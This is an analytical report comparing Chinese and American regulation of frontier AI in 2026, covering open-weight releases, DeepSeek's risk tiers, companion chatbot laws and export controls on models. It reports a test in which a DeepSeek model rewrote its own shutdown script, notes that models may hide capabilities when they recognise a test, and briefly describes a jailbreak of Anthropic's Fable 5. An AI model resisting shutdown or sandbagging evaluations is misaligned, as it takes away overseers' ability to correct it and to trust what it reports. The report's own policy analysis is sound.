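Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced in October 2026 as its most capable open-weight model. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), it removed cyber-related data from the training material and the environments in which the model practised tasks, but tried to keep general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". TC260 had recommended the same method for weapons knowledge a year earlier.

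Leaving out training on hacking has an advantage over a filter on a website, because it affects every copy of the model's weights. But it probably can't entirely remove the ability, since general coding skill also helps a model to hack. Anyone with enough computing power and suitable data could try to add the missing training. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders by letting more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A model with weaker hacking skills is also a little less useful to those defenders.

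Developers can also limit the risk of open weights by publishing them later. A developer can first offer a model through its own service, watch for misuse and correct mistakes, and then release the weights if nothing serious happens. Z.ai took a staged approach with GLM-5.3, which Concordia AI covered on September 10, 2026. The weights were public by October 22, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). A few weeks can reveal obvious problems, but probably not what a patient attacker will do with a private copy over a year.

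On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it manages systemic risk, covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek approves web and API services separately from open weights, so it may consider a model safe enough to offer on its website but not to release for download. Before publishing a model's weights, DeepSeek must test the model in all four areas without the safeguards that run on its servers, as Liu (2026) explains in *DeepSeek Issues AI Risk Management Policy*. This rule is sensible because people who download the weights don't get those safeguards.

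DeepSeek then puts the model in one of three tiers for each risk area:

| Tier | The model's ability in that area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below frontier models available only through controlled services | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by the company's ethics committee |
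| L3 | At least equal to those frontier models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and DeepSeek's red line |

The committee has at least seven members from teams such as management, safety, legal affairs and product development, and it can invite outside experts when necessary. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to Ifeng's *DeepSeek Discloses AI Systemic Risk Management Policy* (2026).

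The tiers are based on how much a release would add to what people can already download. If a stronger hacking model is already public, releasing a weaker one makes little difference. This approach also means DeepSeek does not have to choose a fixed threshold that would soon be out of date. However, the baseline changes as other developers release models. Once a careless competitor publishes a dangerous model, a slightly weaker one from DeepSeek falls into L1, even if neither should be public. If every developer followed the same rule, the baseline could only rise. DeepSeek's red lines could prevent this if they were absolute, but L1 does not require the extra analysis of those red lines.

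A Concordia AI test from about a week before the policy came out shows why the channels need separate approval. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. The 40% figure is the relevant one for people who run the downloaded weights. The test does not measure how often the model would resist shutdown in ordinary work, but 12% is still a poor result for a service with its safeguards on.

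Concordia AI's wider monitoring does not suggest that voluntary measures have solved the problem. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI launched a new version of its monitoring platform in July, so a change in method might explain some of the rise.

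Liu doubts that companies will follow their own safety rules when these conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek's policy will first be tested in this way when one of its models reaches L3. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but no Chinese rule requires DeepSeek to follow its policy, so the company could rewrite it if it became inconvenient.

### Whether filing could include capability tests

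The filing system might be a quicker route. If the CAC already tests chatbots for content, it could also test them for hacking skills or knowledge of biological weapons, perhaps without any new law.

Article 17 of the 2023 measures requires a security assessment for services that can influence the public, but it doesn't list what the assessment must cover. Those details are in TC260's standard, which TC260 can change without an amendment to the measures, as it did when it replaced the 2024 requirements. It could add a section on dangerous capabilities in the same way. The standard would still be only a recommended one, though a company that wants a filing number has little choice but to follow it. The new clause in the Cybersecurity Law, which mentions risk assessment, would make such a change easier to defend.

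Officials also seem willing to improve their tests. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the CAC, said in September that China lacked regular, professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. China National Radio's *What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (2026) also quotes another expert, Li Yangchun, on combining companies' own assessments with outside checks and spot checks by regulators. That combination would suit tests for dangerous capabilities well, since companies have little reason to look hard for them in their own products. But Wang's list covered only attacks on models and the quality of their safeguards, and did not include the harm a model could cause, for example to a hospital's network.

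The practical obstacles are larger than the legal ones. A reviewer can check whether an answer breaks content rules by reading it, but to measure hacking ability, testers need to give a model tools and let it attack a realistic network for hours or days, in an environment it can't escape from. Provincial offices may not have people who can do this. Many of the services that go through filing, such as small cartoon generators, also pose no hacking or biological weapons risk, so testing them for it would waste time. Regulators would have to select the most capable models for testing, and the intelligence factor in TC260's risk grading could help them.

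Parts of the tests might also need to stay secret. China publishes much of the method for its content test, but it could hardly publish a full set of questions about making a nerve agent. And a model that recognises a test might hide what it can do, as TC260 points out in version 3.0.

Slow standard-setting is another problem. TC260's earlier requirements came out in February 2024, and the standard that replaced them took effect 21 months later. A developer might release several generations of models in that time. TC260 could publish a shorter technical document first, as it did in 2024, and turn it into a national standard later.

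Even a very good test would apply only to companies that want to offer a service to the mainland public. A developer could still use an untested model internally, and might be able to publish its weights if it ran no public service. To cover those cases, the CAC and the other regulators behind the 2023 measures would have to change Article 2. They could do so without the legislature if they required only a filing or a report. But a licence to train or release a model would need a law or a State Council regulation, because Chinese ministries cannot create new licences on their own.

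## Rules for particular uses of AI in both countries

Both countries also regulate particular uses of AI. These rules apply to a general-purpose model when somebody uses it for one of those purposes, and they mostly bind the company using it. For example, from January 2027, a landlord in Colorado will have duties under the state's AI law if a language model ranks people who apply for a flat, but not if it only drafts letters.

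### China's rules from news feeds to avatars

The CAC has tended to write new rules whenever a new kind of AI service became popular. Each set has its own trigger:

| Subject of the rules | In force since | What triggers them |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Using an algorithm to select, rank or push online information to users in China |
| Deep synthesis | January 10, 2023 | Using AI to generate text, sound, images or virtual characters for an online service |
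| Labels on AI-generated content | September 1, 2025 | Generating content for the public or distributing it online |
| Companion services | July 15, 2026 | Offering the public an AI that imitates a person and provides continuous emotional interaction |
| Digital virtual humans (avatars) | Draft of April 2026 | Offering online services that use such figures |

China's recommendation rules cover video feeds, search results and online shops, according to Han Kun's 2026 overview of Chinese AI regulation. Providers must let users turn off personalised recommendations, and they can't use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. The same duties apply if a shopping app replaces its ranking software with a language model.

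These rules also introduced the algorithm filing, which the CAC reused in its 2023 measures on generative AI and again in the companion rules.

The deep synthesis provisions apply to anyone who uses the technology to provide online information services in China. Han Kun explains that they bind "technical supporters" as well as providers. A company that supplies a voice-cloning model to a dubbing app may have to file its algorithm, even though it never deals with the app's users. This is one of the few Chinese rules that cover a model's supplier, but it applies only when a service uses the technology.

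The labelling rules require one label that users can see or hear, such as a caption on a video, and another hidden in the file's metadata that identifies the service that produced it. Platforms must look for the hidden label and warn users if they find one, or if a file without one seems to be AI-generated. Someone who generates a fake video on a home computer with an open-weight model can easily leave out both labels, so the rules then depend on whether the platform can detect that the video is AI-generated.

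In one 2026 enforcement case, the Sichuan company's mini-program was taken down, partly because of missing labels. Losing its product is a serious penalty for a small developer even without a fine, and adding a caption takes very little effort.

The draft on digital virtual humans would add rules for AI characters with a face and body on screen. Another Han Kun analysis from 2026 places the draft between the companion rules, which deal with emotional interaction, and new standards for humanoid robots. These categories overlap, so an animated AI girlfriend that talks to subscribers could fall under the rules on deep synthesis, labels, companions and virtual humans at once, even if one general-purpose model writes all its dialogue.

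### Liability when a Chinese chatbot is wrong

In autumn 2026 China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on generative AI that bases liability on fault. Under this approach, a provider is liable for a user's loss from a false answer only if it failed to take proper care, for instance by ignoring a defect it knew about. Strict product liability would be harsher, because a provider could be liable for harm caused by a defect even if it had been careful.

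Suppose a chatbot invents a university's application deadline and a student misses the real one. Under fault-based liability, the student might well lose a lawsuit against the provider, because language models sometimes make such mistakes even when their developers take reasonable precautions. This standard protects providers from paying for every error, but it leaves some people without compensation for their losses.

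The CAC's rules could become more important in court, because a missing warning or a skipped assessment might help a user prove fault.

### How US agencies apply older laws

American federal agencies can regulate many uses of AI without an AI statute. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, regulates medical devices, including software whose maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA sorts devices by risk, and the riskier ones generally need its clearance or approval before sale.

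If a company builds a tool on a general-purpose model and sells it to hospitals to find tumours in scans, the FDA can require evidence that it does so reliably. But medical device law usually does not apply to a general chatbot whose developer makes no medical claims for it, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

If a device is built on another developer's model and that developer replaces the model with a new version, the evidence from the old version may no longer apply. The device maker needs a contract that keeps the old version available, or it has to test the new one before using it.

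The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to notify an applicant when it refuses them a loan, whether a loan officer or a language model assessed the application.

### State laws on decisions and intentions

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before its main duties took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. It will apply to decisions made from January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The old law required developers and users of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care against discrimination and to carry out annual impact assessments. The new one drops both requirements (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

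The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers "consequential decisions" in seven areas: education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. The law applies when technology that processes personal data plays more than a trivial part in such a decision and affects its outcome. Ranking or scoring people counts, but summarising their documents for a human reader generally doesn't.

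A company that uses the technology must tell people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it in plain language, including the technology's role. The person can correct wrong personal data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

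General-purpose chatbots are excluded if nobody markets, configures or intends them for use in consequential decisions and their acceptable use policies prohibit that use. ZwillGen, a law firm, expects most general-purpose chatbots to qualify if companies configure and govern them properly. For a large developer, much of the work of qualifying may be writing one paragraph in its terms of use.

A landlord who ignores that paragraph and has the chatbot rank applicants probably can't rely on the exclusion, because the landlord intends exactly the use it rules out. The developer would still have few duties, since the law requires documentation from developers only for uses they marketed, configured or contracted for. This divides responsibility fairly for one rental decision. It works less well if the model ranks applicants with foreign names lower in thousands of rentals, because each landlord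 sees only a few results and the law doesn't require the developer to look for the pattern.

Under Colorado's law, a lender whose federal notice also covers what the state requires does not need to send a second one, and the law makes accommodations for FDA-regulated medical devices, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The state attorney general must adopt detailed rules before January, and the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* includes a draft from August 2026.

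Texas instead bases liability on intent. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. The attorney general enforces the act and must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation. A developer whose model encourages self-harm by accident can argue that it did not intend this, so the law is better suited to deliberately harmful products than to the unexpected behaviour of general-purpose models.

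### Companion chatbots in California and China

California and China both regulate chatbots that act as friends or partners. California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. China's rules followed on July 15, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports.

SB 243 covers chatbots that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Enacts Landmark Age Verification, Social Media Warning, and AI Chatbot Safety*. It excludes customer service bots. Because the definition depends partly on what a chatbot can do, it can cover a general-purpose product not sold as a companion. CalMatters (2025) gives ChatGPT as an example.

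China's *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026, Japanese translation by City-Yuwa) cover services offered to the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character and way of communicating and provide continuous emotional interaction. Article 2 excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants and teaching tools, unless they involve such interaction. The December 2025 draft covered human-like AI more generally, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

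California's wider definition makes sense because people confide in general-purpose chatbots even when the company didn't intend that use. But it also covers products that most people use for homework or spreadsheets. Under China's narrower definition, a work assistant that a lonely user talks to every night is hard to classify. The legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) argue that the Chinese measures need clearer definitions that combine a general description with a list of examples.

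The main duties in SB 243 and the final Chinese text compare as follows:

| | California, SB 243 | China, final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out who is a minor | Extra duties apply if the operator knows | Operator must collect users' ages and take effective measures to identify minors |
| Virtual partners or relatives for minors | No ban, but limits on sexual content | Banned |
| Parental consent | Not required | Required for other companion services for children under 14 |
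| Reminders about long use | At least every three hours, for known minors | Every two hours of continuous use, for all users |
| Signs of suicide risk | Refer the user to crisis services under a published protocol | Intervene, and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Safety assessment | None | At launch, after major changes, and at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users |
| Main sanctions | Lawsuits by injured people | Orders to correct or stop the service, and fines of up to 200,000 yuan |

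**Age.** SB 243 gives operators a reason not to ask how old their users are, because its extra duties depend on whether an operator knows a user is a minor. California's Digital Age Assurance Act weakens that incentive by requiring apps to request a user's age bracket from the operating system or app store. Providers should identify more children under China's approach, but adults lose some privacy because they also have to give their age and, where necessary, an emergency contact to a service that records their personal conversations. The Chinese measures partly address this by requiring separate consent before a provider trains a model on sensitive personal information from chats, unless a law allows training without it.

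China requires the reminder after two hours, an hour sooner than California's SB 243, and requires it for adults too, which SB 243 does not. Neither reminder ends the conversation, and a user who is already dependent on a chatbot will probably dismiss it. China also bans chatbots from flattering users so much that they become emotionally dependent. This rule addresses the cause of dependence more directly, but a regulator would have to decide when ordinary friendliness becomes excessive.

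China requires every companion service, however small, to undergo an assessment when it launches. It requires another when the service reaches either of two thresholds for user numbers, by which time the service may have changed a great deal. The assessment covers training data, users' ages, time spent on the service, and how the provider handles emergencies. It does not specifically cover dangerous capabilities such as hacking, even for a service with 50 million users.

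The provider does the assessment itself and sends the report to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews reports every year and can inspect the company. App stores must check whether a companion app has completed its assessment and filing.

The maximum fine under the Chinese rules, roughly $30,000, is small for a large company and applies only when a violation harms somebody's life or health. A lawsuit in California could cost much more, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the right to sue has drawn attention for this reason. But somebody has to be injured and go to court first, while Chinese officials can order a correction before that happens.

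California's rules will soon be closer to China's. In 2025 Newsom did not sign another chatbot bill that child advocates considered more protective than SB 243. On September 10, 2026, he signed SB 1119, which OpenAI supported. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after harmful exchanges with ChatGPT. It sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

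From July 1, 2027, operators must assess the risks to children before they offer a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and must submit to independent audits, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters (2026). The audits are stricter than China's self-assessments in one respect, because an outsider must certify the result under penalty of perjury. The law also deletes SB 243's duties for known minors. California statutes normally take effect on January 1 after the governor signs them, so if the deletion takes effect then, children could have less protection for the six months before the new duties begin.

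### What a company adapting a model has to do

If a start-up gives a general-purpose model the personality of a supportive friend and offers it as an app, the start-up takes on duties in both countries, even though the model's abilities hardly change.

California's SB 243 requires a start-up that offers an AI friend to write a protocol for responding to suicidal users and publish it on its website. The start-up must disclose that the friend is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Every three hours, it must also remind users it knows are minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. From July 1, 2027, it must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. It doesn't need state approval before launch. These duties don't depend on training compute, so they are the same whether the start-up's model is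 below or above SB 53's threshold.

In China, the start-up can use the lighter registration procedure if it directly calls a model that has already been filed. It also has to file its algorithm and send its safety assessment to the provincial office. The app needs modes for minors, a two-hour timer and an easy way to leave a conversation. If the start-up fine-tunes the model, it also takes on duties for the training data, such as checking that the data comes from lawful sources and assessing the safety of any synthetic data. It has to do another safety assessment when it reaches 100,000 monthly users.

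Separate measures from spring 2026 require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees, and require an expert review for some high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). A product designed to form an emotional bond with its users could plausibly need such a review.

If a start-up builds its app on another company's model, and that model tends to agree with everything a distressed user says, the start-up can write new instructions or add a filter, but only the developer can retrain the model. Dong and Wang propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers in China. Separate duties would help if they required the developer to disclose how its model behaves in long emotional conversations and to warn its customers before changing it. Otherwise, the start-up has to negotiate these terms by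 contract, and a small customer has little bargaining power with a company that supplies thousands of apps.

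## Export controls on AI models in both countries

Export law can control who receives a copy of a model, which China's filing system and the American state laws do not. A model's weights are a file, and a government can require a licence to send that file abroad, just as it can for the blueprints of a jet engine. The requirement applies whether the recipient wants the model for tax advice or for hacking.

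Export law gives both national governments binding power over general-purpose models, which few other laws in either country do. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports. China's Foreign Trade Law lets the commerce ministry and other departments list technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Neither law stops a company from training a dangerous model or deploying it domestically.

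### The 2025 rule on model weights

The first American control on AI models was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department published in January 2025, in President Biden's last days in office. It lasted four months and hardly took effect. The framework covered advanced chips and the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, stresses that it treated destinations differently according to their "sensitivity". Companies based in close allies could often have received weights without a licence, while companies elsewhere would have needed one.

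Open weights were exempt, since a licence can't stop a foreign company from downloading a public file. Closed models weaker than the best open model were exempt too, so each strong open release could have reduced the number of controlled models. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the framework.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

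On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump's order on voluntary review, the Commerce Department applied export law to two Anthropic models by name: Claude Fable 5, which was on general release, and Claude Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before exporting either model or giving access to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees.

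The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for something the published regulations otherwise allow. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog places the letter under Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, which covers risky uses and users. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* gives the statutory basis as the section of the 2018 act on interim controls for emerging and foundational technologies. The stated reason was an "unacceptable risk" of military intelligence use, according to The Executive Brief's *Trump export control order forced Anthropic to disband Mythos derivative Fable 5*.

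Such letters can be issued quickly because few people have to approve them. S&P Global reports that Under Secretary Kessler, whose bureau runs export controls, said they need no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm and had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). A French engineer on a work visa in Ohio counted as foreign, and an internet address shows roughly where a user is but not the user's citizenship. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality in an evening, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

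Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether there was a serious danger. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The method essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It added that testers, including some from the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

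In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the vulnerabilities. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own safeguards. But according to Gizmodo, Lutnick's letter didn't mention cybersecurity. That omission makes the problem hard for Anthropic to fix.

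In late June, a second letter from Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos 5 again after Anthropic addressed the risks that worried the government, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, the Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Access was back by July 1, after 18 days offline.

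### Export powers and hosted models

The June order showed that the government can use export law to recall a hosted model, meaning one that runs on the developer's servers. The government got two models off the market within hours, without a safety statute. This worked because Anthropic controlled the only lawful way to reach them, which would not have been true if their weights had been open.

The order was poorly suited to the danger of a jailbreak, though, because by its terms it applied only to foreigners. That included a Canadian hospital's security team but excluded American criminals. In practice it affected everyone, because Anthropic couldn't tell which customers were foreign. If the company had already verified nationality, it could have kept serving all Americans, including any who knew the jailbreak. Axios also reports that losing access weakened the cyber capabilities of American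 allies.

It is also unsettled, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, whether a provider "exports" anything when a foreigner uses a hosted model. When somebody in Berlin sends a prompt to a model in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and only text crosses the border. Mayer Brown describes controls on access to a model as unprecedented, and a June 18 letter from Rep. Liccardo's office to Lutnick called the order a significant new use of export powers. The department withdrew the controls without settling the question, so the next provider to receive a letter imposing such controls will face the same uncertainty.

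Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet make perfect safeguards. This argument is convincing for a single minor jailbreak, but weaker as a response to the official's complaint, which was about how the company reacted to the problem.

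### What China proposed in October 2026

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the others concern medicine and solar power. Companies may not export prohibited technology at all, and they need a licence for restricted technology. The main AI entries are:

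| | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | Models that provide services after training on China's "core data", its most sensitive category | Models that provide services after training on "important data"; core technology of models above a threshold |
| **Agents** | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Other agent technology above set performance levels |
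| **Hacking** | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI that helps find software vulnerabilities |
| **Hardware** | None | Some AI chip designs and fast connections for large computing clusters |

Rong (2026), in the magazine Nanfengchuang, lists three thresholds for large models. Meeting any one of them is enough:

- at least 10²⁶ operations of compute
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- capability that ranks in the world's top ten

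The parameter threshold is much easier to reach than the compute threshold, because only active parameters add to a model's training compute. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. China's list would cover this model, but California's SB 53 would not, because training it takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the law's 10²⁶ threshold.

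Rong names Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 as Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. A company can count its model's parameters, but the model's rank can change as soon as a competitor releases a better one.

The thresholds for agents are based on performance. For example, an agent's planning technology is restricted if it can break a task into at least 20 subtasks with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of them. An agent's scores depend heavily on the tasks in the test, so two companies with equally good agents could reach different conclusions about whether they need a licence.

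### Which Chinese exports need a licence

The ministry's main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Its answers to reporters, published by CCTV News, lead to very different results for the same restricted model:

| What the company does | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an API, website or app | Not covered |
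| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not covered |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Covered |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Covered, but eligible for an automatic licence |
| Publishes the weights of a new model | Covered, but eligible for an automatic licence |
| Shares technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers | Not covered |

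An automatic licence is close to a notification, since the ministry expects companies to be able to export almost as soon as they apply. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies in AI, Biomedicine and Solar Power* (2026) confirms that future open releases can use this route. ERNIE 5.0, one of the models Rong names, is closed, so it can't rely on the exemption for public technology.

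One duty has applied since October 16 and will continue until the final catalogue takes effect. Companies must register with the ministry before they export any of the listed technologies. They must register if they transfer ownership of a technology, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control, even if the deal was already under way. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, released models openly and licensed them for use abroad by October 22.

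The registration duty may partly fill a gap in China's domestic rules, because a developer that publishes model weights without running a public service may now have to inform the commerce ministry before a release. The ministry's stated purposes are to learn what companies want to export, improve its management and guard against export risks, and it has not presented registration as a safety test.

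### The ministry's talks with developers

The commerce ministry had discussed tougher measures with developers earlier in the year. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported talks between the authorities and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Commerce ministry officials led the talks, which covered both open and closed models, according to *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026). Officials also considered making the theft or leaking of AI technology a national security offence and limiting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups.

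The October proposal is milder on access because it does not restrict websites or APIs and makes open releases easy. Companies' objections may explain part of the difference. Two lawyers who took part in discussions on the catalogue told Yuyuan Tantian that the published text reflected many of the companies' concerns. The outlet is state-affiliated, but such concerns are plausible, since a ban on foreign API customers would have immediately cost the companies revenue.

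### How the controls compare

| | US rule of January 2025 | US order of June 2026 | China's proposal of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Weights of the largest closed models | Two named models from one company | Listed technologies, including large models and agents |
| Trigger | 10²⁶ operations or more | A letter to the company | Size, capability, training data or sensitive use |
| Foreign use of a hosted model | Not covered | Licence required | Not covered |
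| Open weights | Exempt | No provision, since both models were closed | Exempt if already public; automatic licence for new releases |
| Status | Withdrawn before most companies had to comply | Lifted after 18 days | Draft, with registration already required |

China's proposal is much closer to the American rule of 2025 than to the order of 2026. The proposal and the 2025 rule both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and neither restricts hosted access. Export law is an exception to China's usual focus on services, because a model can be on the list before anyone offers it to the public.

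A Chinese developer can also read the proposed thresholds and plan around them, while Anthropic learned of its licence requirement at the end of a working day. The American method's one advantage is that officials can act against a danger that no list anticipated.

### Keeping an advantage and preventing harm

A government may restrict a model to keep an advantage over a rival or to prevent anybody from doing damage with it. One way to tell these aims apart is by when the restriction can end, since a restriction meant to keep an advantage can end once the technology is out of date, while one meant to prevent harm can end once the model is safer.

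By that test, the June order was mainly about harm. Kessler said it was based on an evaluation of the "risks of the dissemination of the model", and officials lifted the controls after Anthropic dealt with those risks, even though better safeguards against hacking would have left Fable 5 nearly as useful to a foreign competitor's programmers. The order's reference to military intelligence and its focus on foreigners suggest that officials were also concerned about rivals, but export law would have pushed the department towards that wording whatever its motive. The 2025 rule was more clearly about advantage, because it sorted recipients by country.

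China's proposal contains strong evidence of both aims. The ministry says it wants to prevent loss of control and stop malicious groups from obtaining tools that could attack critical infrastructure. Its ban on exporting AI for malicious code fits this aim well because it applies however the technology compares with foreign products.

Much of the rest looks designed to protect an advantage. The ministry plans to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced, even though an old hacking tool can still do damage. A model's place in the world's top ten is also a better measure of its competitive position than of its danger. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, cites analysts who want to prevent the "outflow of core technologies". AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid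 US rivalry* (2026) also links the proposal to competition between China and the United States.

Rong traces part of the policy to Manus, an AI agent developed in China. The company behind it moved to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026, and the company announced in August that it would remain independent. The new registration duty covers this kind of change of control. The sale would have moved valuable technology to an American competitor, but it would not obviously have made the agent more dangerous.

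Neither aim explains the lenient treatment of open weights, which give rivals and criminals the same access as everyone else. China probably also wants foreign developers to build on its models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that developers around the world have been turning to Chinese models as a cheaper alternative to American ones, and strict licensing would drive some of them away. These aims would conflict if a Chinese company wanted to publish a general-purpose model that was the best available at finding software vulnerabilities. An automatic licence would help such a model spread, and the ministry could not undo that later.

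## Which stages of a frontier model's life the rules reach

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The model's compute is three times California's threshold, and the company's revenue is four times the state's threshold for a large frontier developer. Suppose a second company, in Shanghai, has the same revenue, model and plans. The table shows how the rules of early December 2026 apply to both companies.

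| Stage | Shanghai company: Chinese rules | Californian company: SB 53 | Californian company: federal arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No filing. Officials learn nothing yet | Binding: publish a safety framework and follow it. Officials get no notice of the training run | Voluntary. Officials learn what the company tells them |
| Internal use | No filing. Officials learn nothing yet | Binding: send summaries of risk assessments. Officials get the company's own account | Voluntary, as above |
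| Testing before release | Binding only before a public service: a content test. Officials get the results with the filing | Binding: do what the framework promises. Officials see a summary at release | Voluntary. Officials can test the model if the company gives them access |
| Public chatbot | Binding: filing before launch. Officials see the documents and try the service | Binding: a public report. Officials learn what the public learns | Voluntary review, as above |
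| Sale through an interface | Binding if the service is for the public. Otherwise officials may learn nothing | Binding: the same report, due at first outside access | Voluntary review, though an export order can bind one company |
| Open weights | Binding: probably registration with the commerce ministry. Officials learn of the export, not the dangers | Binding: the same report | No restriction. Officials can download the model like anyone else |
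| Serious incident | Binding for illegal content and network security incidents. Officials may learn little about the model | Binding, but mostly only if somebody is hurt. Officials get a short report | No duty specific to AI |

### Before anyone outside has access

The Shanghai company can train the whole model without telling the CAC. General laws on personal data still apply, and the ethics measures of spring 2026 may require a review committee, but the company sets up that committee itself. Officials will not ask where the training data came from until the company wants to launch a public service, perhaps a year later.

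A Californian developer that intends to pass SB 53's computing threshold has duties from the first day of training. But the law doesn't require it to announce the training run, so officials might first learn of the model from a press release. The disclosure statement that New York will require from January 2027 won't describe the model either.

The difference is largest if both companies use the model internally for six months before any customer sees it. The model might write most of their code and run experiments on its own successor. No Chinese AI rule requires a report on this internal use. California's summaries cover "any assessment" of the risk, according to the bill's digest, as reproduced by the law firm Sidley. The Office of Emergency Services therefore sees only what the company chose to assess, and has no copy of the model to check it against. Legislators also removed these assessments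 from the bill's public disclosures, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, so the public can read how the company plans to handle the risks but not what it found.

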